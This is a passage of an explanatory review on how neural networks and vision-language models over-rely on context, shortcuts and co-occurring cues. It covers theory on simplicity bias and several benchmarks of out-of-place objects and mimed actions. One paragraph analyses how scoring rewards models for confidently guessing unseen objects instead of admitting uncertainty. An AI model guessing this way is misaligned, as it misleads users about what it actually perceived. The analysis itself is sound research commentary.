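A newer proof, in LaBonte and Muthukumar's *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), covers a small network that learns its own features. In its task, the label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input is informative alone, so the network has to combine them. A third input matches the label in most examples. The network learns the third input first, and the stronger that input becomes, the more slowly the network learns the other two. If examples where the third input contradicts the label are rare enough, then as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and to zero on the rest.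 This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the real rule if the third input were absent.

The proof assumes that the share of contradicting examples shrinks as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, the network eventually learned the real rule, using different neurons from those that had learned the easy cue, but it also kept the easy cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive a formula for how long an idealised one-neuron network takes to learn the real rule. If the weight on the real rule starts at 0.01, the formula gives a learning time about 3 times as long when 1% of examples contradict the easy cue, and about 22 times as long when 0.1% do, compared with when 5% do.

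Something similar seems to happen with real pictures. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) finds that scientific imaging networks trained on infrared images handled the minority of difficult cases by slightly extending patterns they already used. Learning new patterns would have been harder and helped with only a small part of the data. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data. The early layers contributed to the problem mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the later ones mostly by losing information about the object. A model can therefore lose some of its ability to recognise the object and also give it too little weight.

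### When the easier cue is less reliable

The model with one weight per cue eventually weighs its cues correctly. If the cues are independent given the label, each weight settles at the logarithm of the cue's likelihood ratio, so the model applies Bayes' rule. Deeper networks can give more weight than this to a cue that is easy to extract. Posture is often easier to extract than a phone because an arm covers far more of the picture.

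Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. The networks used only the digits. Randomising the digits reduced performance to chance, while randomising the vehicles made essentially no difference. This tendency to learn the simplest sufficient rule is called *simplicity bias*. In artificial data, networks still relied on the simple cue when it could give at most 95% accuracy and the complex cues were always right. They also remained confident when the complex cues contradicted the simple one.

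Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data with two cues and compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They counted a network as biased only if it relied on a cue more than that classifier did. When the less predictive cue was sufficiently more available, the networks relied on it more than on the other cue. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in networks without nonlinear units.

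For a wide network with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues also derive which of two cues has more influence. Write a for a cue's availability and ρ for the proportion of cases in which it is right. Under their approximations, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger value of

$$a \times z(\rho)$$

where z is the same conversion to the normal curve as in the formula for d′. For a posture that is right 95% of the time, z is 1.64, and for object evidence that is right 99% of the time it is 2.33. The posture therefore has more influence once it is about 1.4 times as available. The result gives only the order of the two cues, not the size of the difference.

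To test availability in pictures, they drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and varied their sizes. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. They then trained the same kind of network to tell water birds from land birds in photographs where the bird itself predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Accuracy on these mismatched pictures improved when the bird was made larger, or when patches of the background or its colour were removed. So the network relied on backgrounds partly because they were large and colourful, and the statistics of the data justified only some of that reliance.

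### Whether more data helps

A network with few examples may have no good reason to learn a complicated rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express this as a cost in bits, the unit of information. The total cost of a rule p is

$$L(p) + N \times D(p)$$

where L(p) is the length of the shortest description of the rule, N is the number of training examples and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed for each label because the rule predicts it imperfectly. A simple rule has a small L, but its errors add to the bill with every example. A complicated rule with fewer errors becomes cheaper only when N is large enough.

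Suppose that a rule for recognising the phone takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule for recognising the posture, and that the phone always predicts the label correctly. The table shows how many pictures are needed before the object rule takes fewer bits overall, and how much of the original training signal for learning the object remains after the model has learned the posture.

| Pictures in which the posture misleads | Push left to learn the object | Pictures needed for the object rule to be cheaper |
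|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 35,000 |
| 1% | 4% | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 877,000 |

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on coloured digits by training networks on data sets of different sizes. The size at which a network switched from one cue to another correlated closely with the predicted size (0.976 across their configurations). They estimated the complexity of each rule from how quickly a network learned it, so they could not predict the switch from the pictures alone.

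More data can also increase reliance on context. In a second set of experiments, each picture carried a small watermark that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but there were many watermarks to memorise. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on the shape, and with more they switched to the watermarks. In the driver example, if posture indicates the right answer more often than a blurred view of the hand does, extra pictures of the same kind will not make a model rely on the hand instead. The model needs pictures in which the posture is less informative or the hand is clearer. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from an audit of 194 models.

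### Action cues that engineers build in

Engineers also deliberately design models to use actions as clues to objects. In *Objects in Action* (2007), Abhinav Gupta and Larry Davis used a single Bayesian model to recognise objects, human movements and the effects of those movements together. If a movement looks like drinking, the object is more likely to be a cup, which helps when clutter or a plain shape makes the cup hard to recognise. Bangpeng Yao and Li Fei-Fei (2010) applied a similar idea to photographs, using the arrangement of people and objects. A tennis racket may be thin and blurred, but the player's pose can help to identify it, and a visible racket can help to identify an unclear pose.

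Later systems detect *interactions*, such as a person riding a bicycle, and have to learn some of them from very few examples. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Human-Object Interactions with Action Co-occurrence Priors*, counted how often pairs of actions appear together in the training labels. Each entry in their table is an estimate of

$$c_{ij} = P(\text{action } j \mid \text{action } i)$$

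In pictures where someone is holding a hair dryer, the probability that the person is also operating it is 0.958, while in pictures where someone is cutting a cake, the probability that someone is also blowing on it is 0.005. The system uses these probabilities to group actions that can occur together and to provide additional targets during training. It also uses them to adjust the model's answers afterwards, raising the score for "operate" when it has detected "hold".

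Mean average precision rose from 13.09 to 15.92 for interactions with fewer than ten training examples, and from 19.09 to 20.59 for all interactions. This measure combines the proportion of reports that are right with the proportion of real cases found, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gain was larger where direct training evidence was scarce, as we would expect from a useful prior. But the final adjustment uses only the model's earlier scores and the table, so it will also lower the score of a real but unusual combination. The counts cover only which actions go together once there is an object, so this is not a test of whether an action makes a model misidentify the object.

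In *Detecting Human-Object Interactions via Functional Generalization* (2020), Bansal, Rambhatla and colleagues use the fact that people look much the same when they handle similar objects. In a training example of someone drinking from a glass, they replaced the word "glass" with "bottle", "mug", "cup" or "can" and left the person's appearance unchanged. The system could then learn "drink" for objects that people rarely or never drank from in the training images. This similarity also limits what posture can reveal about an object. If people hold a mug and a can in the same way, the posture has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between them, and only evidence from the object itself can distinguish them.

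Their experiments also show how strongly co-occurrence shapes a model's answers. They measured how closely a model's predictions linked horses with riding. The link scored 0.275 in the test data, 0.498 for a model whose training pictures of horses all showed riding, and 0.124 for a model trained without any riding pictures.

### Body pose and handguns

A surveillance camera often shows a handgun as a few dark pixels, partly behind a hand. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes a detector that also uses the person's pose. The system first locates 25 points on the body, such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and uses the arms to find the hands. One part of the network processes a close-up of the hand, and another processes a stick figure of that side of the body. The network then combines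 the two to predict whether the hand is holding a gun.

This detector beat the best earlier method by 4.23 to 18.9 points of average precision, depending on the test. Only part of that gain came from the pose, because the new detector also used close-ups of hands. Adding the pose gained 4.7 to 10 points over the same detector without the stick figure. The reported precision and recall can also be used to calculate how many guns each version found and how many false alarms it gave.

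| Test pictures | Guns present | Found without pose | Found with pose | False alarms without pose | False alarms with pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube clips | 297 | 219 | 249 | 6 | 22 |
| The same, darkened | 297 | 196 | 227 | 5 | 27 |
| The same, at half size | 297 | 225 | 260 | 8 | 25 |
| Surveillance scenes | 300 | 61 | 101 | 2 | 11 |

With pose information, the detector found between 30 and 40 more guns in each test, but it also raised 9 to 22 more false alarms. Both changes follow from Bayes' rule, because the pose determines the answer when the pixels in the hand are ambiguous. A shooting stance can therefore lead the detector to find a gun it would otherwise have missed, or to mistake a dark, blurred object for a gun. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues show one picture in which the pose and an object in the person's hand together caused such a mistake.

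Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often people carry guns where the camera is. Each test had 300 pictures and about as many guns, while an ordinary street camera might record for years without showing one. The false alarm rate on the street could be lower than in the tests, because few people stand as if they were shooting, or higher, because many hold phones. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues name phones, keys and wallets as possible sources of false alarms and leave them to later work. Their 3,000 training pictures contained 3,160 guns, so the network probably saw very few people aiming something harmless. If so, as with the driver's posture, it had few examples showing that a shooting stance can occur without a gun.

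Pose information can also prevent some false alarms. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues (2025) show an example in which a detector mistook a student's book for a gun without pose information but not with it. Their final system first looks for guns, then reports a threat if one is close enough to a hand. This rule can reject a gun-shaped patch on a wall, but not a phone mistaken for a gun, because the phone is in a hand. They report much higher accuracy for the final system, but they had also added 9,000 training pictures, so the improvement may have little to do with pose. They list only 50 of the 9,500 pictures in the full collection as benign.

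### Captions, language and guessing

Vision-language models learn largely from pictures with captions, and captions rarely mention what is missing. Someone describing the driver with an itch might write "a man driving" but is unlikely to write "a man with no phone in his hand". The training data therefore contains many captions that connect a hand at the ear with a phone and few that connect it with an empty hand. Caption writers also infer things they cannot see. If they write "talking on the phone" when the hand hides the phone, the caption trains the model to make the same inference from the posture.

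One common training method gives the model a batch of pictures and captions and rewards it for matching them correctly. If only one picture in the batch shows a driver with a hand at the ear, the model can match it with "talking on the phone while driving" from the posture alone. It would need to check the hand for a phone only if the batch also contained a similar driver without one and a caption that described the difference.

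Language provides another cue. A model that writes its answer word by word predicts each word from the picture and the words before it. After "the driver is holding a", the word "phone" is fairly likely whatever the picture shows. If the text already makes the right word probable, 1 − p is small and training does little to make the model use the picture. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes this in language models, where learning to recognise a familiar phrase reduces the error on the next word even if the model has learned nothing about the deeper meaning. *PragMatch* (2026) cites an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which vision-language models answered questions about diagrams better than chance even with the diagrams removed.

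The way developers score answers can then make a model more willing to state what it expects. Suppose that the hand is out of view and the posture makes a phone 60% likely. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I cannot tell" earn nothing, answering "phone" earns 0.6 points on average. A model that cannot see the object therefore does best by always naming whatever the context makes most likely. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks for language models reward guessing in this way. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, guessing "phone" would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would be worthwhile only when the model was more than 75% sure.

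## How well do models recognise objects in the wrong setting?

Computer vision researchers have tested models on out-of-place objects since at least 2012, when Myung Jin Choi, Antonio Torralba and Alan Willsky collected photographs of such objects for *Context Models and Out-of-Context Objects*. For *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona trained models on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and tested them on photographs from cameras in other places. The models made many more errors on the new backgrounds. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into other photographs. A detector sometimes missed the pasted object or changed its answers about other objects in the picture.

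Xiao and colleagues separated objects from backgrounds more systematically in 2020 and found the loss of 6 to 22 percentage points mentioned earlier. In *When Pigs Fly*, Philipp Bomatter and colleagues (2021) used computer-generated rooms to make objects float, change their size or move them to the wrong room, much as Biederman and colleagues had done with line drawings. Vision-language models learn from far more pictures than most of these earlier models, and they can answer questions about almost any object. Newer benchmarks test whether vision-language models still depend on the setting.

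### Unexpected objects and missing ones

After a pilot experiment with 50 pictures, Li and colleagues built ORIC, a benchmark of 2,000 yes-or-no questions about 1,000 photographs. They presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Half of the questions are about an object that is present but unexpected, and half are about one that is absent but expected. The photographs come from COCO, a large collection in which people have outlined and named the objects.

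To find unexpected objects, the researchers sorted the objects in each photograph by area and treated the larger half as the context. They gave GPT-5 the names of these larger objects, but not the photograph, and asked whether one of the smaller objects was also in the photograph. If GPT-5 answered "no", they could use the smaller object in a question.

The researchers used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to find objects that were expected in a photograph but absent from it. For each photograph, they found the most similar other photograph, then checked which objects missing from the first best matched the second. For example, a kitchen without an oven might resemble a kitchen that has one, so "oven" would get a high score.

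The prompt for the first step oddly tells GPT-5 not to rely on common sense or on which objects usually occur together. But a list of names provides no other basis for an answer, so GPT-5 would have to answer "no" about every object if it followed the instruction literally. It may have ignored the instruction, since Li and colleagues found a wrong label or a poor choice of object in only 2% of the 300 questions they checked by hand.

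The table compares ORIC with POPE, a 2023 benchmark with the same kind of question about objects that mostly suit their pictures. The scores are macro F1, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The last column is d′, the sensitivity measure from the experiments with people, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | POPE | ORIC | Unexpected objects missed | Absent objects reported | d′ on ORIC |
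|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 | 25% | 15% | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 29% | 13% | 1.66 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 88.1 | 74.4 | 19% | 32% | 1.35 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 85.0 | 72.5 | 8% | 45% | 1.51 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62% | 8% | 1.08 |

GPT-5's 13% follows from its overall share of "yes" answers. The best models got about one question in five wrong, compared with half for guessing. The pilot suggested a much larger failure, with scores falling to around 60. But the researchers chose the pilot questions by hand, and with only 50 questions, a score of 60 has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

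The models also differ in how readily they report that an object is present. Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects named in a text, found nearly all the unexpected objects but also reported almost half of the absent ones. Its F1 score is lower than LLaVA's although its d′ is higher, so a stricter threshold for reporting an object might have improved its F1 score.

### Do models see unexpected objects less well?

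ORIC has the same problem that Hollingworth and Henderson found in the 1982 experiment on people. The d′ in the table combines hits on objects that don't suit the picture with false alarms for objects that do. The invented viewer from earlier said "yes" more often in living rooms but was equally sensitive in both settings, with a d′ of 1.09. A test like ORIC would combine this viewer's hits from the street (60%) with false alarms from the living room (40%), giving a d′ of only 0.51.

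In a further experiment that helps with this problem, Li and colleagues replaced the unexpected objects, or the expected but absent ones, with objects chosen at random.

| Model | Random objects found | Unexpected objects found | Random absent objects reported | Expected absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83% | 74% | 3% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 72% | 4% | 16% |
| InternVL3-9B | 81% | 69% | 2% | 18% |
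| Emu3-Chat | 67% | 49% | 3% | 19% |

All four models answered "yes" less often when asked about unexpected objects that were present, and much more often when asked about expected objects that were absent. A response bias towards the answer that suits the scene would produce both changes.

A random object in an ordinary photograph usually suits the picture, while a random absent object usually doesn't, so hits and false alarms can be compared for the same kind of object. For Qwen3-VL-8B, d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes present objects from absent ones, is about 2.6 for objects that don't suit the picture and 1.9 for objects that do. For GPT-5, it is about 2.3 and 1.9. By this rough measure, the models were no worse at telling whether an unexpected object was there, but they needed more evidence to report it.

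One weakness of the calculation is that an expected but absent object may look like something in the picture. In the pilot, one question asked about a sheep in a picture of a cow. A model might mistake the cow for a sheep mainly because the animals look alike, rather than because the setting is rural. Such questions would lower d′ for objects that suit the picture.

The selection method may also have made some questions harder than the setting alone would. CLIP picked the absent objects that it rated most plausible, and models trained on similar pictures and captions may share its mistakes. GPT-5 helped to choose the questions and was also one of the models tested. But its drop on unexpected objects was between those of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-9B, so the selection doesn't seem to have lowered its score more than theirs.

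### Are the unexpected objects just smaller?

Choosing objects from the smaller half of those in each picture makes ORIC's present objects smaller overall than POPE's. Small objects make up 45% of present objects in ORIC and 28% in POPE, while large objects make up 14% in ORIC and 37% in POPE. Models miss more small objects in any setting, so size could explain part of the drop.

The results by size let us estimate how much. Suppose a model found small, medium and large objects as often as it does in POPE, but the mix of sizes was the same as in ORIC. The middle column below shows what share of the objects present it would find.

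| Model | POPE | POPE results with ORIC's mix of sizes | ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89% | 86% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 85% | 72% |
| InternVL3-9B | 90% | 88% | 73% |
| Emu3-Chat | 82% | 77% | 51% |

The mix of object sizes accounts for 3 to 5 points of the 14- to 32-point drops, or about a fifth. The true share may be somewhat larger, since ORIC objects could be smaller within each of the three broad size groups. But the share of large objects that the models found was also 10 to 22 points lower in ORIC than in POPE, and small size can't explain that.

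These objects may be harder to recognise for reasons besides size, since some may be half hidden or seen from an awkward angle. Li and colleagues had people label 200 of the questions, but used their answers as a second answer key instead of scoring them, so we don't know how many of the questions people would also get wrong.

### Replacing one object in the same picture

Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*. They replaced an object in 1,862 COCO photographs and kept the rest of the picture. In an office, for example, they replaced a laptop on a desk with something else.

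The researchers measured how well an object fits a scene by how closely the words for the two are related, using numerical representations of word meanings. For each photograph, they looked for replacement objects with low, medium and high fit that were similar in real-life size to the original. An image generator then drew the replacement where the original had been. As a control, it also drew a new object of the original kind, such as a different laptop. Six vision-language models, none newer than 2025, had to name the object in a marked region. An answer counted as correct if its meaning was close enough to that of the right name, so "SUV" was accepted for a car but "truck" was not.

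Averaged over the models, accuracy was about 80% for both the original objects and redrawn ones of the same kind, so redrawing an object evidently doesn't make it hard to recognise. Accuracy was about 50% for replacements with high fit to the scene and about 40% for those with medium or low fit. A wrong setting can't explain most of this drop, because it occurred even with replacements that fit the scene well.

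Another likely reason is that the original objects were common things, while the replacements came from a list based on 1,854 kinds of object, many of which models see less often. The generator also partly followed the outline of the object it replaced, which likely contributed too, since a piece of ham replacing a laptop could come out laptop-shaped.

The 10-point difference between high and low fit is a better measure of the effect of the setting. It is still confounded, because Merlo and colleagues chose the high-fit replacements partly for their similarity to the original object. A model that guessed the original object would be closer to the right answer when the replacement was high-fit.

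### Hiding the object or the context

Merlo and colleagues then added visual noise, which changes pixels at random, to the object, the context or the whole picture. If the context misleads a model about an ill-fitting object, hiding the context should help. The results over all six models matched this prediction. For most objects, performance was best with moderate noise on the context, but for ill-fitting objects it kept improving as the noise increased.

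The improvement was very small, however. The score used in the statistical analysis measures how well the answer matches both the picture and the correct name, and is typically around 0.7. A one-standard-deviation increase in context noise raised the score by about 0.002 for ill-fitting objects and lowered it by about 0.002 for the originals.

The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, a small model that they studied in more detail.

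| Object | Clear picture | Heavy noise on context | Moderate noise on object | Moderate noise on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 85% | 44% | 47% |
| Same kind, redrawn | 85% | 84% | 52% | 58% |
| High fit | 52% | 49% | 15% | 24% |
| Medium fit | 38% | 37% | 10% | 15% |
| Low fit | 38% | 38% | 4% | 10% |

When the object was clear, hiding the context made almost no difference to this model, even for objects that didn't fit. The gap between high and low fit narrowed only from 14 points to 11. If the noise hid the scene, most of the gap came from the objects themselves. But some of the scene may have remained recognisable through the noise, in which case the comparison understates the scene's influence.

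The context mattered more when the object was hard to see. The model correctly named 4% of the out-of-place objects when moderate noise covered only the object, and 10% when the same noise covered the whole picture. The object was equally degraded in both cases, so the clear surroundings must have made the model's answers worse.

But they may not have done so by suggesting a likelier object, because objects that fit the scene also became easier to name when noise covered everything. Perhaps a noisy patch in a clear photograph looks like a strange object or a fault in the picture, while noise over the whole photograph looks like ordinary grain.

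Heavy noise on the object gives clearer evidence that the model guesses from the scene. With the noise added, the model still named 23% of the original objects but fewer than 1% of the ill-fitting ones. Its correct answers were also closer in meaning to the scene's name than its correct answers for clear pictures. Under Bayes' rule, the scene should count for more when the object provides little evidence, and people also rely on it more in that case.

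### The same test without editing

To check whether editing had affected the results, Merlo and colleagues also tested LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B on the VISIONS image set. Its makers took 1,136 photographs of indoor scenes, such as kitchens and waiting rooms, containing objects that did or did not belong there.

The model named 38% of the fitting objects and 23% of the ill-fitting ones, so editing can't be the only source of the difference. With heavy noise covering the setting, it named 33% and 22%, so most of the gap remained, as it did with the edited pictures. The setting helped the model somewhat with fitting objects, but there is no sign that it made ill-fitting ones harder to name.

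Another possible problem is that the edited pictures understate the effect of a wrong setting. Merlo and colleagues used LLaVA, an earlier relative of two of the tested models, to check that each new object was visible, and discarded pictures that failed. This removed badly drawn objects, but it may also have removed well-drawn ones that LLaVA failed to recognise because they were out of place.

### Where the model directs its attention

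When a vision-language model produces a word, numbers called *attention weights* determine how much it draws on each part of its input. Merlo and colleagues compared the weight on the object with the weight on the rest of the picture in each layer of the network.

Attention to the object was higher, mainly in the middle layers, when the model named it correctly. It was also higher when the object fitted the scene poorly, even if the model then gave the wrong name. So the model's errors on odd objects do not seem to result from a lack of attention to them. The model may have detected that something was out of place without identifying it, as people can with an octopus in a farmyard.

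Attention fell as fit increased, reached its lowest point for objects that fitted fairly well, then rose slightly for those that fitted best. Merlo and colleagues compare this with a 2024 eye-movement study by Claudia Damiano and colleagues, which found that people look more at both very expected and very unexpected objects. The resemblance is weak. The curve accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation that a straight line leaves unexplained in COOCo, and about 4% in VISIONS. A high attention weight on part of a picture also doesn't show what information the model used from it.

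### Removing the background

In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) showed two models 2,392 objects from ordinary photographs, each both in its photograph and alone on a grey background. The models had to choose each object's name from eight options. When the objects were shown alone, LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy rose from 62% to 71%, while InternVL3.5-14B's fell from 91% to 76%.

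The seven wrong options were objects typical of other kinds of scene. In a photograph of a bathroom, a model could often find the right answer by choosing the object that belongs in a bathroom. This may explain part of InternVL's advantage with the background, so the results don't clearly show that context distracts one model and helps the other.

LLaVA may also have improved simply because the grey background left only one object, whereas the question about the full photograph did not indicate which object it meant. All the objects were in their usual settings, so the experiment doesn't measure how a wrong setting affects either model.

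The background affects how a model represents an object internally, as well as which answer it gives. Vilas and colleagues compared the numbers that each model computed for the object's part of the picture with and without the background. On a scale where 1 means no change in direction, the average similarity was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL. The representations changed less for objects that the models identified correctly, although a change doesn't necessarily make a representation worse.

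The models could also infer the scene from the object. When they saw only one object, LLaVA picked the right scene from eight options in 59% of cases and InternVL in 53%. If any scene in which the object occurs counted as right, both scored about 85%. They did better with objects that rarely occur in other scenes, which suggests that they had learned which objects and scenes occur together. An out-of-place object might therefore mislead a model about the scene, as such objects misled people in Davenport and Potter's experiment.

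### Familiar things with a detail changed

Removing backgrounds helped most in a different kind of test. For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail of familiar things, giving birds three legs, adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and removing a piece from a chessboard. They also altered optical illusions so that the well-known answer was wrong.

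Five models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images in the main test, they got 17% right, and 76% of their answers were the usual ones, such as two legs for a bird. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose to 38% and the share of usual answers fell to 35%.

"Background" here covers more than scenery. For the animals, Vo and colleagues describe cropping the picture to the lower half, which contains the legs. That removes the scenery but also the head and most of the body, so the model may no longer recognise the puma, in which case its knowledge that pumas have four legs has less influence. Flags and chessboards have no scenery to remove. Most of the improvement may therefore come from making familiar things harder to recognise, and the result is weak evidence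 of the effect of a setting such as a kitchen or a street.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote the subject's name above the picture, for example "Adidas" above a shoe with four stripes. Accuracy fell from 17% to 13%. The name is context in the sense used here, but it probably had this effect by cueing what the model had already learned about the logo.

One of their tasks does isolate context from stored knowledge. It uses grids in which the number of dots or strokes in each cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. The grids were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Although the odd cell contained just a few clear marks, the models gave the right number for it only 22% of the time. Of their wrong answers, 56% were the number that would have fit the pattern.

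### Was the evidence available to the model?

People who looked at the animal pictures for two seconds could count the legs almost perfectly, according to Vo and colleagues. Moondream-2B, a small model that marks the location of each item before counting, answered 74% of the leg questions correctly, while the five larger models averaged 2%. So the extra legs were visible, but the larger models failed to use that evidence.

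Vo and colleagues tried to find out where LLaVA-OneVision loses visual evidence. The model has a vision component that converts the picture into numbers and a language component that answers the question. A simple classifier trained on the vision component's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The complete model was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and almost always answered "four".

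This seems to show that the language component overrides what the vision component has detected. But the classifier may have learned something other than the number of legs. For both this test and the main one, Vo and colleagues had an image generator draw a normal animal and then add a leg. If only the five-legged pictures went through the second step, the classifier could have identified them by traces of editing.

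A version with plain rectangles avoids this problem. The classifier distinguished four from five rectangles 99% of the time, and the complete model did so 66% of the time. The model therefore loses some information even without a familiar animal, but it loses more when its stored knowledge favours another answer. Cropping the animals to their legs removed a misleading cue and made the model answer "four" less often (78% of the time), but its accuracy fell to 42%.

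### Newer models and pictures with people

All the scores above are for models from 2025 or earlier, and leading models have improved a lot since. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 31% on the test by Vo and colleagues, compared with 20% for o4-mini, the best of the original five. More than half of that gain came from counting chess pieces, where it reached 85%. GPT-5 counted the animals' legs correctly only 5% of the time. Grok 4, also from 2025, scored 18% overall.

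*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, a benchmark from November 2026, again finds that models do poorly on objects that appear outside their usual context. The commercial models it tested include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are older than GPT-5. The results therefore add evidence of a known weakness, but they don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 perform.

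We also learn little from these benchmarks about the driver with a hand at the ear. Merlo and colleagues built COOCo from a collection that leaves out pictures with people and animals, because both strongly attract viewers' attention. This makes the effect of the scene easier to isolate, but COOCo therefore contains no postures or grips and cannot be used to measure action cues.

ORIC includes people, but when Li and colleagues chose the unexpected objects, they gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects in each picture. GPT-5 could learn from the list that a picture contained a person, but not what the person was doing.

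## What do models report when an action does not fit its setting?

Suppose a video shows someone boxing in a library. The bookshelves might lead a model to report that the person is reaching for a book (*setting on action*), or the punches might lead it to report a boxing ring (*action on setting*). If the person is wearing boxing gloves but only waving to a friend, the gloves might lead the model to report boxing (*object on action*). If the person is punching with bare hands, the punches might lead the model to report gloves (*action on object*).

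When the question is about the action, the person's movement is the direct evidence, and the setting and objects are context. In the example of the driver with an empty hand at the ear, the action affects the judgment about an object. Researchers have mostly tested how settings and objects affect judgments about actions instead.

### Mimed actions

People can usually recognise a mimed action without the objects or scenery that normally accompany it. For *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) collected 713 YouTube clips of mimed actions, covering 50 of the 400 actions in Kinetics, a large collection of labelled videos. A standard video network trained on Kinetics recognised 74.5% of ordinary clips but only 8.6% of mimed ones. When soccer players celebrated a goal by pretending to bowl with the ball, the network reported a shot at goal. When someone mimed playing the piano on a table covered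 with a cloth, it reported a back massage.

Weinzaepfel and Rogez covered the people in the Kinetics videos with grey boxes to find out how much a network could learn from context alone. A network trained on the original videos still named 38.7% of the actions in the covered ones. A second network, trained only on the covered videos, named 65.7% of the actions in the originals, just 8.8 percentage points less than the first, and was better at recognising basketball and tractor driving. The boxes moved with the people, so they may have revealed something about the movements. Even so, the result suggests that a network can learn to recognise most Kinetics actions without learning what they look like.

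Another network, which used features from a body-pose detector, recognised fewer ordinary clips (32.8%) but more mimes (14.2%) than the standard network. Its advantage came from the 584 mimes in which neither the scene nor any object fitted the action. It recognised 12.7% of these, compared with 4.5% for the standard network. On the other 129 mimes, the published percentages imply about 22% for the pose network and 26% for the standard one.

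Missing context probably doesn't explain all of the failures. Mime artists exaggerate, and the standard network recognised 4.9% of their clips and 9.8% of other people's. The 400 labels also include fine distinctions, such as which food someone is eating. Each clip has its own performer and camera angle, so comparing clips can't isolate the effect of the setting.

### The same mime on different backgrounds

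Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, used motion capture to record two actors and transferred their movements to an animated character. Their benchmark, MIME, contains 86 mimed actions. The same movement can appear on a blank background, on a photograph that fits it (a basketball court for a basketball shot) or on one that misleads (a living room), so MIME can test how changing only the setting affects which action a model reports.

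Models either chose from four options, where guessing gives 25%, or answered in their own words. The table shows the percentage of right answers for four of the six models and for people.

| | Blank, four options | Fitting, four options | Misleading, four options | Blank, own words | Fitting, own words | Misleading, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 | 29.1 | 73.3 | 31.4 | 2.3 | 27.9 | 8.1 |
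| Qwen 2.5 VL (7B) | 39.5 | 68.6 | 32.6 | 5.8 | 38.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41.9 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 11.6 | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3 | 68.6 | 37.2 | 19.8 | 51.2 | 12.8 |
| People | 99.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 93.4 |

Given four options, Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised 45 of the 86 mimed actions on a blank background, 59 on a fitting one and 32 on a misleading one. People did almost equally well on all three backgrounds.

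A fitting background might help a model recognise the movement, or it might reveal the answer without it. Cho and colleagues chose the wrong options at random, after excluding the actions most similar to the right one. A model given only a basketball court could therefore usually pick "basketball shot" over "playing harp" and "using phone". The researchers did not test the models on the backgrounds alone, which would have shown how often the background is enough to pick the right answer.

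Phi 3.5 did little better than guessing when the mimes appeared on a blank background, but it had the highest score of all six models when the background fit the action. It is unlikely to have gained 44 points by seeing the movements better, so it probably inferred most of its answers in the second case from the background.

Misleading backgrounds seem to have stopped Gemini from recognising more than half of the mimes it could otherwise recognise. If it either recognises a mime or guesses at random, its score of 52.3% on a blank background means that it recognised about 36% of the mimes. The same calculation gives about 16% on a misleading background. These figures are rough because there were only 86 mimes. Any photograph may also make the character harder to see, so a neutral photograph would have been a better control than a blank background.

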